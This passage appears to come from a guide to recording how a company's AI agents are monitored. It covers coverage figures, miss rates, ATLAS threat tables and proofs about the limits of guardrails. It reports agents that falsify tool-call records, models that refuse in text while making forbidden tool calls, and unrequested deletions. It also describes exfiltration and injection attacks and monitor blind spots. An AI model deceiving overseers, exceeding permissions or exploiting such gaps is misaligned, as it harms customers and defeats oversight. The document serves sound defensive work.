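The last column is there because a channel that nobody counts is left out of the total. If Brackwell had forgotten the supplier's agent, its reported coverage would have been higher, at 920,000 of 988,000, or 93.1%.

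The second row has a different problem. A coding agent may issue one command that runs a script, and the script may do dozens of things that the monitor never reads. The security vendor Sysdig claims that for every action an agent writes in its log, about seven processes doing the work are visible at the kernel, the core of the operating system. Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents*, a product announcement, reports this figure as an "early insight" and gives no sample or method.

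At that ratio, Brackwell's 180,000 commands would start about 1.26 million processes. This doesn't mean that six actions in seven are secret, since running a program's tests, for example, can start many processes, all of them expected. But the claim is plausible, and it shows why a coverage figure needs a unit. Brackwell checks 92% of tool calls but has no figure for the share of processes it checks.

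Sysdig addresses this by monitoring the kernel as well as the agent's own software. This would help with scripts, and with agents that falsify their tool-call records, as some of OpenAI's did. It helps less with refunds, because kernel monitoring can show that an agent opened an encrypted connection to the payment service, but that alone doesn't show whether the refund was 127 or 12,700.

### When the text refuses and the tool call goes ahead

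Some companies check what an agent writes and assume its actions will match. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested that assumption on six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. They gave the models mock tools in six regulated settings, including finance, employment and pharmaceuticals, and planted personal data for the tools to return. Each setting had seven scenarios designed to elicit forbidden access and two with legitimate requests.

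Each scenario was run with three system prompts: one neutral, one that stressed safety and one that encouraged tool use. The runs also varied in whether the request named the tool, and whether software ignored, logged or blocked forbidden calls. With three repetitions, this produced 17,420 usable runs. Fixed rules scored the tool calls, so no model had to judge them.

Even with the safety prompt, models attempted a forbidden call in 219 runs where their final reply refused the request. That is about 5% of the forbidden-access runs with that prompt, and it happened with all six models. In the worst combination, GPT-5.2 with the prompt that encouraged tools, 211 of 266 refusals came with a forbidden call, so a monitor that read only the final replies would have counted all 266 as successes.

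The study scored only the last message, so some models may have fetched the data, recognised the problem and then refused. This is better than passing the data on, but they would still have made the call. In most settings, any call to a tool holding sensitive data counted as forbidden, a stricter rule than many companies would apply. The models date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

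The wording of the system prompt changed the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 to 57 percentage points, depending on the model. For GPT-5.2, that share was 73% with the safety prompt and 16% with the prompt that encouraged tool use, so the share with a forbidden call roughly tripled. If a new prompt tripled Brackwell's harmful calls to 300 a month, about 71 would get through, even though the monitor's coverage and miss rate hadn't changed. Brackwell's record should therefore name the prompt version in use when it made its 1 in 10,000 estimate.

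Blocking also reduced leaks of personal data. With the neutral prompt, the share of runs that combined a forbidden call with personal data in the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points. The models tried forbidden calls about as often as before, though the test was too small to detect a change of less than about 10 points. The blocking software is Cartagena's own open-source product. Brackwell shouldn't expect blocking to make its agents try fewer forbidden calls.

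### The threat table

The next part of the record lists the threats and the tests for each. Many companies start from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. ATLAS groups attackers' methods, called techniques, under their aims, called tactics. The 2026.07 release (MITRE, 2026) has 16 tactics, such as gaining initial access, stealing credentials and exfiltrating data.

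One technique, "Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation", is especially relevant to tool calls. Zenity, the security vendor that worked on it with MITRE, describes an attacker prompting an agent to send out sensitive data inside an apparently legitimate action, such as an email or a customer record update. A monitor that only checks whether the agent may send email will allow this.

But all 16 ATLAS tactics describe what "the adversary" is trying to do. An agent that deletes shared files because it misread a request has no adversary, so ATLAS doesn't cover it and Brackwell has to add such threats itself. Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on this kind of overeager action.

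| Threat | Source | Last test | Harmful test calls | Missed | Miss rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund before the goods are back | Own list | 3 November | 100 | 4 | 4% (2–10%) |
| Customer data sent out through a permitted tool | ATLAS | 5 November | 80 | 12 | 15% (9–24%) |
| Action caused by instructions in a customer's message | ATLAS | 5 November | 70 | 14 | 20% (12–31%) |
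| Deletion that nobody requested | Own list | 10 November | 50 | 21 | 42% (29–56%) |
| Refund split across several accounts | Own list | Never | 0 | – | Unknown |

Brackwell's 17% comes from the first four rows, which total 51 misses in 300 test calls. That average depends on how many calls the testers wrote for each threat. If 70% of real harmful calls were unrequested deletions and the other three threats made up 10% each, the same monitor would miss 33% of them. A customer whose data an agent could delete should look at the fourth row and ignore the average.

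Under the strict definition, Brackwell's threat coverage is four out of five, or 80%, and the deletion row counts as much as the refund row. Anyone who reports the percentage should include the table.

ATLAS also grades the evidence that attackers can use each technique. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced the three grades: "feasible" for techniques that have worked in research, "demonstrated" for those that have worked in an exercise against a realistic system, and "realized" for those that attackers have used in a real incident. A company with little time could test the realized techniques first. The grade doesn't indicate whether a particular monitor would catch the attack.

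The ATLAS catalogue keeps growing, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques coming from a single project, according to MITRE (2026). If a company had tested detections for 40 of 100 techniques and the list grew by 45, its coverage would fall from 40% to 28% with no change to its monitor. The record should therefore include the ATLAS release as well as the test dates.

### Can a fixed set of guardrails be complete?

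The last row is untested, and Brackwell may never be able to finish its list. Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. His employer, NIST, presented the paper in June as a mathematical proof based on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that a finite set of rules can't prove every mathematical truth.

Vassilev starts with the prompts that a policy blocks, of which there are infinitely many because an attacker can always add harmless words to the front of one. He then considers the statement that a certain prompt cannot be compressed to *n* bits or fewer, meaning that every program that prints it is longer than *n* bits.

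Suppose a checker could prove, for some prompt and a very large *n*, that no program shorter than *n* bits prints that prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs, stop at the first such proof and print its prompt. Apart from a fixed amount of code, this program has to store only the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits, so for large *n* the program is much shorter than *n* bits. This contradicts the proof, because the program prints the prompt. The checker can therefore never find such a proof, although the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.

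This is a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and it holds for any checker that never proves a falsehood. The problem is the next step, where Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any policy. The statement the checker can't prove is about how far a prompt can be compressed. A guardrail can block a prompt without determining this, and the policy already blocks every prompt in the proof.

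A policy that blocks everything is a counterexample. It has one rule, and the theorem applies to it because, beyond a certain length, no checker can prove that a particular prompt is incompressible, yet no prompt gets through. Such a policy is useless, but it shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem. The paper's version for systems with a limited prompt length has the same gap. That version also includes a case in which the statement about compression is false, and the paper counts the checker's failure to prove it as a success for the theorem.

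*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to safe behaviour and concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every sufficiently complex case that complies with a policy. However, the proof is about certifying that a case both complies and is complex, and the verifier can't prove the complexity. For example, a refund of 127 with a thousand random characters in its note is very hard to compress, but a simple program can check that 127 is below a cap of 200.

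Sounder arguments support a similar conclusion. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must judge a program from its code. In one example, the program searches for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since 1742. More generally, a program can run any computation and misbehave only when the computation ends, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can always tell whether a computation will end. So although a gatekeeper can confirm a violation by observing it, it can't confirm the safety of every safe program.

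This proof doesn't rule out useful guardrails. A gatekeeper can refuse anything it can't certify, though it will then refuse some safe programs. It can also wait for the forbidden action and stop it, as a monitor does when it holds a refund. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million short random programs, and running each one for 128 steps was enough to reveal every known violation. But every gatekeeper that used a shortcut failed on programs he wrote specifically to defeat it.

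*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar result for agents that can run arbitrary programs. If an agent has limited memory and time, it is possible in principle to determine whether it is safe, but the problem belongs to a class with no known fast method. The paper also shows that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together.

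The standard reply is that these theorems rule out a method that works for every program, while engineers only need to check particular ones. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies existential risks, makes this reply to an earlier argument of this kind in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*. Similarly, mathematicians have no general procedure for settling every statement, but they can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

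Both sides are right about different tools. `issue_refund` takes an order, an amount and an account, and Brackwell can write and test rules for those. A command line accepts any program, including ones nobody has thought of yet, so the impossibility results apply to it directly. Brackwell should record that no list of rules for the command line will ever be complete, and rely there on limiting what the agent's account can reach.

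Vassilev has better evidence for his practical point than for his theorem. Human language gives attackers endless ways to disguise a request, and he cites a large public competition in which attacks on agents nearly always succeeded. His recommendations, which don't depend on Gödel's work, are that companies have their own testers attack constantly, update guardrails regularly, and build systems that limit damage and recover quickly.

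### Thresholds, reviewers and failures

Somebody has to read the 3,756 alerts that the monitor raises each month. At four minutes each, they take about 250 hours. Brackwell has three reviewers who can each spend 110 hours a month on alerts, so together they can handle 4,950. They would reach that limit at a false alarm rate of about 0.53%, which gives Brackwell a reason for its threshold. The entries in the record might read:

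- **Alert threshold:** if the false alarm rate exceeds 0.5% for a week, the head of security retunes the monitor or adds reviewers.
- **Test threshold:** no single threat may have a miss rate above 20%. Unrequested deletion fails this test, and the list of limitations explains what Brackwell does about it.
- **Review capacity:** 330 hours a month, of which 250 are in use. A held call that nobody reviews within 30 minutes counts as refused.
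- **Reviewer accuracy:** in November, reviewers wrongly approved 5 of 50 planted harmful calls.
- **Monitor failure:** if the monitor doesn't answer within two seconds, calls that only read data go ahead and all others stop. The on-call engineer gets a page after ten failures.

The monitor flags 76 harmful calls, but at a 10% error rate reviewers approve about 8 of them, so Brackwell stops only about 69. The error rate may be higher than 10%, because reviewers see 48 false alarms for every real one, and Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

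The record should also state whether the monitor enforces its decisions or only raises alerts. Sysdig's policies, for example, start in alert mode and move to enforcement when the customer is ready, according to Help Net Security.

Calls that go ahead during a failure count as unchecked. In a six-hour outage, about 7,700 calls would normally have reached the monitor. If 80% of them only read data, about 6,100 go through unchecked, and the month's coverage falls from 92% to 91.4%. That small drop could hide a serious incident, because an agent can read a customer list during the outage and send it somewhere the next day. Brackwell should therefore record each outage separately, with its times and the data agents read.

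### Changes that trigger a new test

A test result describes one combination of agent, tools and monitor. Brackwell repeats the relevant tests after any of these changes:

- a new model behind an agent or behind the monitor's classifier;
- an edit to an agent's system prompt, however small, given the shifts that Cartagena and Teixeira measured;
- a new tool, connection or permission;
- a change to the monitor's rules or to the information it receives;
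- a new ATLAS release that adds a technique relevant to the agents' tools;
- an incident that the monitor missed.

The third trigger is hard to apply because, as Sysdig points out, an agent can pick up a new skill or connection during a job. Brackwell's simplest solution is to have the gateway refuse tools that aren't on the tested list. For the coding agents, which can install software themselves, the company compares the connected tools with the list every night and accepts that a new tool may go undetected for up to a day.

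The results expire after three months even if nothing on the list happens, because customers change how they write and attackers learn, whether or not Brackwell changes anything.

### Known limitations and accepted risk

Each limitation needs an owner who can act on it. It also needs a compensating control, which is another measure that reduces the harm in the meantime.

| Limitation | Owner | Compensating control | Next step |
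|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight agents contact the payment service directly | Head of platform engineering | Staff compare the ledger with the monitor's log every morning | Remove the credential by 31 January |
| The classifier accepts vague requests as permission to delete | Head of engineering | Agents' accounts can't delete shared storage; backups run every night | No fix known; review every quarter |
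| One agent changes a customer's bank details and another pays a refund to them | Head of customer service | Refunds wait 48 hours after a change of details | Add the sequence to the tests by 15 December |
| Nobody has tested refunds split across several accounts | Fraud manager | Weekly report of refunds by delivery address | First test by 15 January |

The third row shows the kind of combination Franco and Gershenson warn about. Each agent follows its own rules, and a monitor that checks one call at a time would allow both calls. Cartagena and Teixeira cite experiments in which attackers built harmful sequences from individually harmless calls and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

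A compensating control has to work where the monitor fails. Comparing the ledger with the log finds refunds that bypassed the monitor, but not ones it wrongly allowed. To find those, Brackwell would have to check a sample of refunds against the warehouse's own records.

What remains is the residual risk. Each month, about 8 harmful calls bypass the monitor, 16 get past it and 8 get past the reviewers, which makes about 31 before rounding. If the unchecked channels contain 48 harmful calls instead of 8, the total is about 71. The entry might read:

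> We expect about 31 harmful calls a month to take effect, and cannot rule out 71. If each were a refund at the cap of 200, the loss would be 6,200, or 14,200 in the worse case. The finance director accepts losses of up to 10,000 a month until 28 February. Nobody has accepted the loss of production data, and agents hold no credentials that could delete it.

The higher figure exceeds the limit, and the record should show this clearly. The finance director can then pay to close the unchecked channels, ask for a larger sample or raise the limit. The end date also matters, because a temporary acceptance tends to become permanent without one. Money is a poor measure of some of these harms, such as sending one customer's address to another, so Brackwell would need a separate entry for them.

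### How much to publish

A full record would help an attacker. ATLAS lists reading a target's technical publications and blogs as a technique, along with searching for published research on the weaknesses of its models. MITRE notes that company blogs often contain more practical detail than academic papers. Pérez-Acle's experiments also support this, since the programs that beat every shortcut were generated from the gatekeeper's own code.

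Secrecy also has drawbacks. Customers can't compensate for a weakness they don't know about, and a company that is allowed to hide its limitations has less reason to look for them. Determined attackers can also find many weaknesses by trial and error, so secrecy may still protect a company's reputation after it has stopped protecting its systems.

A useful way to sort facts about a monitor's limitations is by whether they help customers or attackers more. An attacker who knows the monitor has a 17% miss rate can expect about one attempt in six to succeed, but can't tell which one. A customer who knows the same figure knows not to rely on the monitor alone. But an attacker who reads "Overnight agents contact the payment service directly" learns where to attack.

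How much detail to publish also depends on whether a limitation can cause harm without an attacker. When the classifier accepts "clean up old files" as permission to delete shared files, the person harmed is likely to be an honest user who made a vague request. Publishing this limitation in full, as Anthropic did for auto mode, gives attackers little help and teaches users to be specific. Publishing limitations that depend on a hostile message calls for more caution.

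Brackwell could therefore publish its overall coverage, the threat table without the test calls, the date of each test, and a general description of each kind of limitation. Customers who sign a confidentiality agreement would also learn which unchecked channels handle their data and which controls they need to run themselves. Only the auditor would see the exact rules, the test calls, the routes that are still open, and the names of exempt users. The test calls should stay private even after Brackwell fixes the weaknesses found with them, because a supplier that saw the calls could tune its classifier to pass them.

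For a weakness that Brackwell can fix, the record could include a publication date as well as a repair date. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and a similar deadline would prevent Brackwell from withholding a weakness indefinitely because it is not yet fixed.

The public still has to trust that the short version is fair. Brackwell can make this easier to check by publishing a SHA-256 fingerprint of the full record on the day it signs the record. The auditor can then confirm that it received the same record and state whether the public version omits any limitation that would change a customer's decision. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the contents, and it stops Brackwell from adding a limitation after an incident and claiming to have known about it beforehand.
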